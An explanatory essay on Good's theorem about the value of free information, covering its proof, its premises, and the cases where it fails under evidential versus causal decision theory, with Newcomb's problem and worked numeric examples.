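# The value of free information under causal and evidential decision theory

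## Evidential and causal decision theory, and the choice to look first

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by finding something out before it chooses. The central result is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. It states that, under certain premises, choosing after seeing free evidence has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. Good used a theory in which an agent's beliefs about the world do not change with the act it is considering. Philosophers later distinguished evidential decision theory (EDT) from causal decision theory (CDT), which can recommend different acts when an act is itself evidence about the world. Whether an agent should always look before choosing may therefore depend on which theory it follows.

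The agent first chooses between looking (L) and going ahead without looking (N), then chooses a final act, A, from a menu that is the same either way. After N it chooses A using its initial beliefs, and after L it also takes into account what it has seen, e. In the coin bet, for example, a coin lies under a cup. A bet on heads gains 1 if the coin shows heads and loses 2 if it shows tails, and declining the bet gives 0. Before deciding, the agent may run a free test, which comes out "yes" with probability 0.8 if the coin shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails.

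A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. The agent's credence in heads, c(heads), is 0.5. Expected utility is the average worth of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. If the agent does not look, betting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the agent should decline.

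A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow treat a question as the partition of its complete answers. For example, the partition for "Who came to the party?" includes "no one", "only John" and "only John and Mary". The two results of the coin test, "yes" and "no", also form a partition. The agent's credence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 in "yes" and 0.55 in "no".

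An agent who learns e updates by conditionalization, replacing each credence c(X) with the conditional credence c(X|e), which is c(X and e) divided by c(e). If the test comes out "yes", the credence in heads rises from 0.5 to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89; if it comes out "no", the credence falls to 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the rule covers cases where learning means becoming certain of a proposition that previously had positive credence.

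### Two ways to weight the states

Let K be a state: a full account of the relevant facts that the agent's acts cannot influence, including what each act would bring about. Evidential and causal agents both ask how good an act would be in each state, V(A and K), and both take an average. (Where a state leaves something to chance, V(A and K) is already an average over the possible outcomes.) They use different weights:

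V(A) = Σ c(K|A) · V(A and K)

U(A) = Σ c(K) · V(A and K)

The sums run over all the states. An evidential agent maximizes V. It supposes that it performs the act, asks how likely each state is on that supposition, and weights accordingly. A causal agent maximizes U and weights each state by its present credence, whatever the act would indicate. Subtracting one formula from the other isolates the disagreement:

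V(A) − U(A) = Σ [c(K|A) − c(K)] · V(A and K)

If the act gives no evidence about the state, every bracketed term is zero and the two values are equal. This is true of the coin bet, because placing a bet gives the agent no evidence about which side of the coin is up.

A causal agent does consider the difference its acts make. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam after studying and 20% confident of passing without studying. The student values studying and passing at 1, studying and failing at −8, passing without studying at 5, and failing without studying at −2. The evidential calculation gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

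A causal agent cannot use "pass" and "fail" as its states, because studying influences them. It needs states such as "would pass either way", "would pass only by studying" and "would fail either way". If studying never hurts, the credences in these states are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, given the student's figures. The student would pass by studying in the first two states, which have a total credence of 0.9, and would pass without studying only in the first, which has credence 0.2. The causal values are therefore again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. The states now describe the act's influence, and a causal agent ignores only what the act indicates beyond that influence.

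### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick with introducing it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

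| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the agent cares only about money, and values each dollar equally. The contents of the box are a state, since nothing the agent does now can change them. But its choice is strong evidence about them. The credence that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, so an evidential agent reckons:

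V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. The predictor's 99% accuracy is stipulated, and the recommendation hardly depends on it. The textbook uses 95% and gets expected values of £950,000 for one box and £51,000 for two. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, requires only an accuracy above 60%. With these prizes, evidential decision theory favors one box at any accuracy above 50.05%.

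For a causal agent, let p be the present credence that the opaque box is full. Then:

U(one-boxing) = $1,000,000 × p

U(two-boxing) = $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for any p. An agent that thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty compares $501,000 with $500,000. An agent that already feels sure it will take both boxes has a p of about 0.01, so it compares $11,000 with $10,000.

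An evidential agent is often described, in the textbook and elsewhere, as picking the act it would be most pleased to learn it was going to perform. One-boxing would be very good news because it is a sign of a million dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, with efficacious acts, which help to produce one. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over which kind of act a rational agent should prefer in Newcomb's problem. The entry's list of attempts to support the causal theory includes a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information.

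### Predicting the later choice

Looking is an act, so V and U apply to it as they do to a bet. But a free look only changes the beliefs with which the agent makes its final choice, so we can't say what the look is worth without some view of what the agent will do afterwards.

The usual way to form that view is sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts what it will choose later and evaluates its present options in the light of that prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates this with Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the sirens. He would most like to sail by unbound, hear the song and carry on home. A naive Ulysses treats this as an available plan and sets off unbound. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that once he hears the song he will want to stay on the island for good, so he rules that plan out. He can then either sail unbound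 and stay with the sirens, or be tied to the mast and get home somewhat humiliated, and he chooses to be tied.

Resolute choice is a rival view on which an agent should carry out the plan that looked best at the start, even if it would later prefer to depart from it. The encyclopedia entry expresses doubt that this makes sense if the agent still has a real choice later. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, its preferences at the time of the later choice should already reflect that, so there is no need to tell it to act against them.

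We can value looking in the coin bet by working backwards from what the agent will do after each answer. After "yes", the agent's credence in heads will be 0.89, so the bet will be worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × (−2), or about 0.67, and the agent will bet. After "no", the bet will be worth about −1.45, so the agent will decline. If the coin shows heads, looking leads to a winning bet with probability 0.8, so V(L and heads) = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it shows tails, looking leads to a losing bet with probability 0.1, so V(L and tails) = 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The agent's credence in each state is 0.5, so looking is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, while declining at once is worth 0.

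The value of a test depends on what the agent predicts it will do after seeing the result. The test is worth nothing to an agent who will decline the bet whatever the result. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser", who conditionalizes correctly on the result and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. In the coin bet, this agent would decline after "yes" and bet after "no". Its average payoff would be 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if the coin landed heads and 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 if it landed tails, so looking would be worth −0.8. An agent who foresaw this and could still decline the bet now would do better to skip the test. The prediction can matter even when the later choice is not perverse. Skyrms's evidential agent turns down a free look under Newcomb's opaque box because of what it expects to do after looking.

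### What "free" rules out

The strength of the claim that free information never hurts depends on what "free" means. Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it takes no money, time or opportunity, and involves nothing else that the agent regards as a cost. Sending a tax return to every accountant in town costs money, and reading everything on a subject before writing about it takes time, so neither is free. By the same standard, hearing a diagnosis is not free for a patient who dreads it.

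A look that is free in all these ways can also spoil the later choice by changing the facts that determine whether it succeeds. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, supposes that an agent may bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel in it. The agent can check by starting the engine and reading the gauge, but the engine burns fuel, and if the level is close to ten gallons, the loss can outweigh the value of the reading. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it early to make sure it is dry.

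This requirement has to hold the state fixed: for every final act A and every state K, doing A in K must be worth the same after looking as it would have been without looking. Pruss uses a coin toss to show why it is not enough to compare each bet's expected utility with and without looking. Suppose a coin has been tossed, and the agent can choose a bet that pays a dollar on heads or one that pays a dollar on tails. An agent who has not looked can expect 50 cents from either bet. An agent who has looked will almost certainly bet on the side it saw, so its expected return, given that it looked and bet on heads, is close to a dollar. Looking has done no harm, but the bet's expected utility has changed, so a test that compared only expected utilities would rule this case out. The case meets the requirement with the state held fixed, because the payoff of a bet on heads depends on how the coin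 landed and not on what the agent knows when it bets.

This condition is easiest to apply when the evidence already exists and the agent only has to learn it. Pruss contrasts learning the result of the previous toss of a possibly double-headed coin with having someone toss it an extra time. If the extra toss never happens, there is no result to hold fixed between looking and not looking. Pruss therefore considers an intermediate case in which the experiment is run but the agent does not learn the outcome. The experiment is harmless if merely running it does not change the expected utility of any bet, and if learning the outcome, whatever it is, does not further change what any bet would pay. Some experiments may allow no such intermediate case, for instance if observing a quantum system produces the result, and Pruss leaves open whether that is a technicality or a deeper difficulty.

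A free look can still change the agent's beliefs about the facts, which, as Ahmed and Salow remark, is the point of looking. The decision to look can also be evidence about the facts before any result comes in. An act is symptomatic if it is evidence for a state it has no tendency to cause, and looking can be symptomatic even when it is free and disturbs nothing. Pruss has to exclude such cases by separately assuming that the probabilities of the results do not depend on whether the agent learns them.

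Suppose that whoever placed the coin in the coin bet tried to guess whether the agent would ask for the test, and tended to leave heads showing for an agent who would. The agent's credence in heads is still 0.5, but its credence in heads conditional on asking for the test is 0.6. It will still bet after "yes" and decline after "no". A causal agent still values the test at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, while an evidential agent values it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Both will take the test. The extra 0.1 comes entirely from the evidential agent treating its own request for the test as evidence of how the coin already lies.

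## Good's theorem and what its proof assumes

Good proved his theorem within the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Expected utilities in Savage's theory have the form of U, with the same weights for every act. The theorem is that U(L), the value of looking first, is never less than U(N), the value of choosing now.

### The proof

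In the formulas below, Σ_K adds up over the states, Σ_e adds up over the possible answers, and max_A takes the largest value that any act on the menu achieves. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility:

U(N) = max_A Σ_K c(K) · V(A and K)

Exactly one answer is true, so the credence in each state is the sum of its shares under the different answers: c(K) = Σ_e c(K and e). Putting this into the first formula gives:

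U(N) = max_A Σ_e Σ_K c(K and e) · V(A and K)

An agent that looks and learns e will pick the act that is best by its new credences, c(K|e). It does not yet know which answer it will get, so it weights each possibility by c(e):

U(L) = Σ_e c(e) · max_A Σ_K c(K|e) · V(A and K)

For a given answer, c(e) is the same positive number for every act, so we can move it inside the maximum without changing which act wins. And c(e) × c(K|e) is just c(K and e). So:

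U(L) = Σ_e max_A Σ_K c(K and e) · V(A and K)

Now write g(A, e) for the inner sum, Σ_K c(K and e) · V(A and K). This is the part of an act's expected utility that comes from the cases where e is true. The two values become:

U(N) = max_A Σ_e g(A, e)

U(L) = Σ_e max_A g(A, e)

Let B be the act that the agent would choose now. Since B is one of the available acts, max_A g(A, e) is at least g(B, e) for every answer e. Summing over the answers shows that U(L) is at least Σ_e g(B, e), which equals U(N).

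For the coin bet, g has four entries:

| | "Yes" | "No" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.40 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.30 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses now has to take a whole row, and the better row totals 0. If it looks first, it can take the better entry in each column, which is 0.30 in the first and 0 in the second. The 0.30 is the bet's value after a "yes" (0.67) multiplied by the agent's credence that a "yes" will come (0.45).

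Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. Suppose the US government wants to maximize the country's total income after tax. It could pick one tax regime for the whole country, or it could give each state the regime that is best for that state. The second scheme does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well overall.

The two values are equal if B is still one of the best acts after every answer. If some other act beats B after an answer with positive credence, that column gains and no column loses, so looking is worth strictly more. In the coin bet, declining is no longer best after a "yes". Suppose a weaker test came out "yes" with probability 0.6 if the coin landed heads and 0.4 if it landed tails. A "yes" would then raise the credence in heads only to 0.6, below the 2/3 at which the bet breaks even. The agent would decline either way, so the test would be worth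 0.

The agent expects to gain from switching only if the answer leaves its old choice no longer among the best, which is the condition Pettigrew (2024) uses in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. A change in what the agent does isn't quite enough, because if a "yes" raised the credence to exactly 2/3, the agent might switch to betting but would expect to gain nothing by it.

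The same reasoning can be used to compare tests. Pettigrew credits the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson with the general result that a more informative free question is worth at least as much as a less informative one. Suppose the agent can run the coin test twice, with independent results. It should then bet only after two "yes" results, because one "yes" and one "no" leave the credence in heads at 0.64. Two runs are worth 0.31, and lifting the cup to see the coin would be worth 0.5. If tests cost something, the agent subtracts the cost from their value. It should pay up to 0.3 for one run, but at most another 0.01 to include a second.

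An agent who looks can still end up worse off. Pettigrew imagines someone who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy outside. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so the person would stay in. They then learn that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, and it turns out to be windy. They get 6, whereas without the information they would have stayed in and got 8. Asking whether it was raining was still a good idea beforehand, because it had a 2/3 chance of leading to an option worth 10 on average and a 1/3 chance of leaving them indoors with 8, for an expected value of about 9.3.

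Savage's Sure Thing Principle also explains why the theorem holds. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one option to another after learning that some proposition is true, and also after learning that it is false, the agent should prefer that option already. As Pettigrew explains, whichever answer the agent gets, it will think its new choice at least as good as the one it would have made in ignorance, so it should already favor looking. Theories that drop the principle, as some do to allow the risk-averse choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, also lose the theorem's guarantee.

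### Ramsey's curve

Philosophers had been asking for decades why we should use all the evidence we have, and Good offered an answer. In 1957 A. J. Ayer put the question to those who think of probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On their view, a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it and another given that fact together with everything else we know, and both figures are correct. Ayer asked why a bettor should go by the second. Good replied that a bettor who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by using the extra evidence. Ayer had asked about evidence that the bettor already has, whereas the theorem is about getting more. Good answered that consulting one's own records is also an observation, and it takes almost no effort.

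Torsell (2024) traces earlier versions of the theorem in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Savage proved the result in 1954, and Good acknowledged a 1961 treatment by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1965 partial proof by Dennis Lindley. Hosiasson argued in 1931 that a person making a series of bets has an expected gain at least as high with more information about the bets as with less. The earliest known proof is in a two-page manuscript left by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930.

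Ramsey's proof uses a curve, φ(p), which gives the expected utility of the best act available to an agent with credence p in some proposition. In the coin bet, p is the credence in heads. Betting has expected utility p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, and declining has expected utility 0, so φ(p) is the larger of the two. The curve is flat at 0 until p reaches 2/3, then rises in a straight line to 1 at p = 1.

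The agent starts at p = 0.5, where the curve has height 0. The test will move it to 0.89, where the height is 0.67, or to 0.18, where the height is 0. The straight line joining those two points on the curve has height 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.3 at p = 0.5. The gap there between the line and the curve is the value of the test. The gap can never be negative, because each act plots as a straight line and φ is the height of the highest line at each p. This makes φ convex, so a straight line joining two of its points never passes below it.

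Ramsey considered an agent that can adjust its act continuously, as a bettor can adjust a stake. According to Skyrms, Ramsey assumed that the best act varies smoothly with p and argued that φ then curves upward everywhere, so any evidence that shifts p has positive value. With only two acts, φ has straight stretches, and evidence that only moves the agent along one of them is worthless, like the weaker coin test. Ramsey also allowed for evidence that makes the proposition more or less probable without settling it.

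### What the proof takes for granted

The algebra is beyond dispute, so any exception to the theorem has to come from its premises. Four of them do most of the work:

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The same credences apply whichever act the agent considers, and whether or not it looks | The weights c(K and e) do not mention A, L or N |
| Looking changes neither the states nor what an act is worth in a state | V(A and K) is the same in U(L) as in U(N) |
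| Exactly one of the possible answers is true, and the agent learns that one | c(K) divides into the shares c(K and e) |
| The agent is certain that it will conditionalize and then maximize expected utility | After e, it picks the best act by its conditional credences |

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists as a requirement that the agent's initial credences be proper and countably additive, meaning that they sum to 1 and still add up correctly over infinitely many possibilities. It credits Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the theorem can fail otherwise, and can also fail for agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers. The first problem does not arise with finitely many states, as in all the examples here.

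Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds if the agent doesn't know in advance which menu it will face, provided that the agent also conditionalizes on the menu when it appears. This proviso matters because the menu can be evidence. If a bookmaker offers the coin bet only when the coin shows tails, an agent that updates on the test but not on the offer could easily do worse by looking at the test result.

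Evidential decision theory does not accept the first premise, and Skyrms points out that the proof does not go through with its weights, c(K|A).

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz finds a further gap in how the proof values looking. The proof weights each answer e by c(e), the agent's initial credence in e, when it should use the probability of e on the supposition that the agent looks. Schwarz calls this step a "hand-wavy shortcut" and gives two conditions that would justify it. First, each answer must be as probable on the supposition that the agent looks as on the supposition that it performs any given act without looking. Second, roughly, an act must be as likely to bring a given amount of utility when the agent has learned e as when e is true but the agent has not learned it. Evidential and causal agents understand "on the supposition" differently, so they can disagree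 about whether a particular case meets these conditions.

### When looking changes what the acts are worth

Looking can do physical damage, as with the lit match and the fuel gauge. Schwarz adapts a case from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele in which it changes only what the agent knows. Someone is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. Before choosing, they can read a plot summary that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 2 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. If they choose now, they will pick the novel and get 10. If they read the summary first, they will pick the biography and get 6, so they should not read it.

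When this person reads the summary, they learn both the plot and that they now know it, and Schwarz argues that the possible answers should include both. The second fact matters because the novel is equally enjoyable whoever the villain turns out to be. Conditional on the butler having done it, the person is still confident that they would enjoy the book, but knowing that the butler did it would ruin it. The fuller answers do not form a partition, because none of them is true if the person never reads the summary.

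A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests treating "read the novel and discover the villain" and "read the novel already knowing the villain" as different acts. Reading the summary then makes the first act unavailable, so the information was never free in the sense the theorem requires. This is a fair way to rescue the theorem, but it means that to tell whether information is free, we have to know whether the agent cares about its own ignorance, as well as whether getting the information takes time or money.

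Schwarz thinks the difficulty is general, since anyone who learns an answer also learns that they have learned it. In many cases this is harmless. The coin under the cup pays the same whether or not the agent knows which side is up. And if the decision to run the test is not evidence about the coin, learning "the test said yes, and I know it" supports heads exactly as much as learning "the test said yes". The extra knowledge matters if the agent cares about it, as in the novel, or if the fact that the agent looked is evidence about the state.

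Other people can also change the payoffs. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* cites a 1971 result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that gaining information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it.

An experiment raises a different problem, because the agent has to bring about the event it hopes to learn from. Pruss's coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. Suppose the agent can bet on the coin's next toss, gaining 1 on heads and losing 2 on tails. Its credence in heads is 0.75, so the bet is worth 0.25 and it would accept. Now suppose it can have the coin tossed once before betting. If that toss lands heads, its credence in heads on the next toss rises to 5/6 and the bet is worth 0.5. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the bet is worth −0.5 and the agent will decline. The extra toss has a 0.75 chance of landing heads, so it raises the value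 of the agent's position from 0.25 to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

The agent clearly should ask for the toss, but Good's theorem does not directly imply this. Pruss holds that in an indeterministic world there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed.

Pruss uses an intermediate case, in which someone tosses the coin but doesn't tell the agent the result, to compare tossing and learning the result with not tossing. If the toss is harmless, the intermediate case is worth the same as not tossing. If learning the result is also harmless, then by Good's theorem tossing and learning is at least as good as tossing without learning, and so at least as good as not tossing.

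### When the answers overlap

The premise about partitions can fail even if everything the agent learns is true. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that may be rose, teal or ochre, each with credence 1/3. If we ask its owner about the color, the owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A gamble gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. It is now worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × (−2) = −1/3, so we should refuse it. If we ask and conditionalize on the owner's words, our credence in teal will be 1/2 after either answer, and we will value the gamble at 0.5. So whatever the color, asking leads us to accept a gamble that we now think is bad.

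Anyone who knows the owner's habits could do better by conditionalizing on the fact that the owner gave that answer. They would then learn from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre, and asking would be worth 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3. Pettigrew reports a 2017 result by Miriam Schoenfield that updating on the fact that one received the evidence maximizes expected utility in cases like this. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can always update this way. For example, someone who glances at a clock with no numerals may not be able to tell exactly what they have learned.

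The economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that the theorem still holds with some overlapping answers. It holds if the agent learns only truths, also learns that it has learned at least that much, and never gets two overlapping answers unless one implies the other. Suppose an agent will learn that a coin shows heads if it does, and will learn nothing if it shows tails. These two answers overlap because learning nothing leaves heads open. But the agent still does at least as well as it would have without looking. If the coin shows heads, the agent makes the best choice for heads, and if it shows tails, the agent does what it would have done anyway.

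### Uncertain evidence and condition M

So far the agent has always become certain of some proposition. Often, though, a glimpse or a half-heard remark makes us more confident of something without making us certain of anything new. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The agent's credences in the members of some partition change, its credences conditional on each member stay the same, and together these determine its other credences. Skyrms sets out a proof by Paul Graves that Good's theorem extends to agents who update in this way.

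Suppose the agent in the coin bet will see the test result only in poor light. It expects to end up either 0.9 confident that the result was "yes" (with probability 0.4) or 0.15 confident (with probability 0.6). Its credence in heads is 0.89 given "yes" and 0.18 given "no", so its final credence in heads will be about 0.82 or 0.29. It will bet in the first case, where the bet is worth about 0.45, and decline in the second. Seeing the result in poor light is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.45, or about 0.18, compared with 0.3 for seeing it clearly.

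Graves's idea was to use the agent's possible later credences in place of the answers. The agent may have no words for what it will see in the poor light, but it can describe where its credences might end up, and exactly one of those descriptions will be true. For this to work, the agent has to trust the process that will change its mind. If c′ stands for the later credences, Skyrms states the requirement, condition M, as follows:

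c(X | the later credences are c′) = c′(X), for every proposition X

The agent's present credence in heads, conditional on its later having a credence of 0.82 in heads, must be 0.82. An agent automatically meets this condition if it is sure it will conditionalize on the true member of a partition.

The theorem then follows from Ramsey's curve. Let φ(c) be the expected utility of the best act for an agent with credences c, and let E be the average over possible later credences, weighted by the agent's current probability for each.

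By condition M, if the agent supposes that it will have credences c′, the value it expects from its later choice is that choice's expected value under c′, which is φ(c′). So U(L) = E[φ(c′)].

Condition M also makes the average of the possible later credences equal to the present ones: E[c′] = c.

Since φ is convex, the average of its values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so E[φ(c′)] ≥ φ(E[c′]) = φ(c) = U(N).

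The proof does not require observations. Skyrms notes that it also covers an agent that gets no new data and merely thinks the matter over, as long as the agent meets condition M. This condition replaces the premises about partitions and conditionalizing, but the other premises remain. The agent must still be sure to maximize expected utility, must weight the states in the same way for every act, and must face the same payoffs after looking.

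Requiring only that the later credences average out to the present ones would not be enough. Suppose the agent in the coin bet knew that it would become certain of tails if the coin showed heads, and certain of heads if it showed tails. Its average later credence in heads would be 0.5, the same as now. But it would bet only when the coin showed tails, so looking would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1. Pettigrew uses a similar example about rain. Condition M rules such cases out, because the agent's present credence in heads is 0 on the supposition that it will become certain of heads.

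Skyrms reads the story of Ulysses in the same way. Ulysses expects the sirens to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that he will come to think the danger very unlikely, he now thinks it likely, so he does not regard their song as a way of learning about the rocks. Skyrms points out that if an agent violates condition M, a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can offer it bets at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee it a loss.

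The theorem can hold under a condition slightly weaker than M. Kevin Dorst and colleagues identified this weaker condition in 2021 and called it Total Trust. As Pettigrew presents it, the agent must now expect any quantity X to be at least t, for any threshold t, on the supposition that it will later expect X to be at least t. Agents that meet this condition value free information before any decision they might face, and agents that violate it will turn free information down before some decisions.

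### Agents that doubt their own reasoning

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that real agents should not be certain that they will conditionalize. A stroke might prevent it, and psychologists have documented many ways in which people misjudge evidence. For the theorem to fail, the agent needs only some credence that it won't conditionalize, even if it actually will.

In one of Neth's examples, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann may bet on either side for the second toss, gaining 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong. Seeing the first toss would be free, but it can't help her, because the tosses are independent. She also has credence ε that seeing it would make her commit the gambler's fallacy and become 0.9 confident that the coin will land the other way next time. She would then make a bet whose expected value is actually −0.5. Looking therefore has an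 expected value of −ε/2, so she should decline to look.

The same can happen with evidence that bears on the choice. Suppose Ann thinks that the coin may be biased, so that her credence in a second head given a first is 2/3, and likewise for tails. She can decline to bet, make a small bet that gains or loses 1, or make a large bet that gains 2 or loses 10. If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she will make the small bet that the second toss will match it, which is worth 1/3. But she has credence ε that she will overreact and make the large bet, which is worth −2 by her present credences. (Neth supposes that overreacting means becoming 0.9 confident, which makes the two bets look equally good. The large bet looks better only above 0.9.) Looking is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative if ε is above 1/7. In that case, Ann should choose without looking.

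Neth proves that any doubt of this kind, however small, makes free information harmful before some possible decision. In the coin test, a "yes" should raise the credence in heads to 0.89, but suppose the agent has credence ε that it would jump to 0.95. The agent is offered a bet that gains 2 on heads and loses 23 on tails, and that counts only if the test came out "yes". This bet breaks even at a credence of 0.92, so the agent will accept it only if it overreacts. By the agent's present credences, the bet is then worth about −0.78, so the test is worth 0.45 × ε × (−0.78), or −0.35ε, and looking is a mistake for any positive ε.

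The result assumes that, given the evidence, the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is in fact best. An agent could gain from departing from conditionalization if its departures happened to be correlated with the truth. Neth shows that, under the same assumption, information is never more valuable to an agent who doubts that it will conditionalize than to one who is sure it will.

Neth suggests that this explains some ordinary cases in which people avoid free information. A patient might skip a blood test because a small rise within the normal range would look like a worrying trend, and a teacher might grade without names to avoid giving too much weight to a student's earlier marks.

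Neth concludes that we should not reject a decision theory merely because it sometimes requires agents to refuse free information, since ordinary expected utility theory does too. This warning is reasonable but does not settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. Ann refuses because she might misread what she sees, but an evidential agent that declines to look inside Newcomb's opaque box can be certain that it will conditionalize correctly and then follow its theory exactly.

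## Why an evidential agent may refuse free information

In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, the experimenter offers to let the agent look into the opaque box before choosing. She warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. Looking costs nothing and doesn't change what is in the boxes, but Skyrms argues that an evidential agent will refuse the offer.

An evidential agent may refuse to look in the box because it would take both boxes whatever it saw. Suppose it sees the million. Its credence that the box is full is now 1, whether it supposes that it takes one box or both. One-boxing appealed to the agent only as evidence that the money was there, and it provides no further evidence once the agent has seen the money. The agent compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 for both, and takes both. If it sees an empty box, it compares $0 with $1,000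 and again takes both. Schwarz makes the same point in *Why ain'cha rich?* about a version with two transparent boxes: evidential and causal agents agree that one should take both.

The agent can work all this out before it looks. It knows that if it looks it will take both boxes, and that the predictor foresees this 99% of the time. Its credence that the box is full, given that it looks, is therefore 0.01:

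V(L) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If it refuses, it will take only the opaque box, which is worth $990,000, as in the original problem. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a variant called Optional Newcomb in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. In this variant, the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. An evidential agent would rather commit itself to one-boxing whatever it saw, but if it can't, it pays the $1 to keep its later self from learning the contents. A causal agent takes both boxes either way, so it does not care whether it looks.

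The case depends on the experimenter knowing about the offer in advance. Without that knowledge, she would predict only what the agent would do if it did not look. The agent knows that it would have taken one box, so its credence that the box is full would be 0.99 even if it chose to look. It could then look, take both boxes and expect 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than it expects from refusing, so it would want to look. It refuses in Skyrms's case only because looking, followed by two-boxing, is a sign that the box is empty.

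The predictor does not have to be very good. Let r be its accuracy, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers and for people who look and people who don't. Then:

V(L) = (1 − r) × $1,001,000 + r × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r

An agent that refuses can take one box, which is worth $1,000,000 × r, or both, which is worth exactly as much as looking. It therefore strictly prefers to refuse when:

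$1,000,000 × r > $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r, so r > 0.5005

This threshold of 50.05% is also the accuracy above which an evidential agent takes one box in the original problem. The thresholds match because an agent that looks will then take both boxes. Even at an accuracy of 60%, the agent would pay up to $199,000 to avoid looking. Below 50.05%, it would take both boxes anyway, so looking would be worth nothing to it.

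### Where Good's proof breaks

Richard Jeffrey gave evidential decision theory its best-known form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey wanted a theory without causal notions, so acts, states and consequences are all simply propositions, and every proposition has a value V. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their credences conditional on it. "I look" therefore has a value in the same sense as "I take one box":

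V(L) = Σ_e c(e|L) · V(L and e)

V(N and A) = Σ_e c(e|N and A) · V(N and A and e)

Skyrms cites a 1980 paper by Adams and Rosenkrantz, *Applying the Jeffrey Decision Model to Rational Betting and Information Acquisition*, as an early source for the point that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory. Good's argument assumes that the agent's acts are independent of the states, and Neth cites the paper to show how the argument fails without that assumption. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) writes in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that Savage's theory relies on acts and states being probabilistically independent, but that its formalism does not make this explicit. The assumption is easy to miss because a formula that uses c(K) for every act cannot represent a dependence between acts and states.

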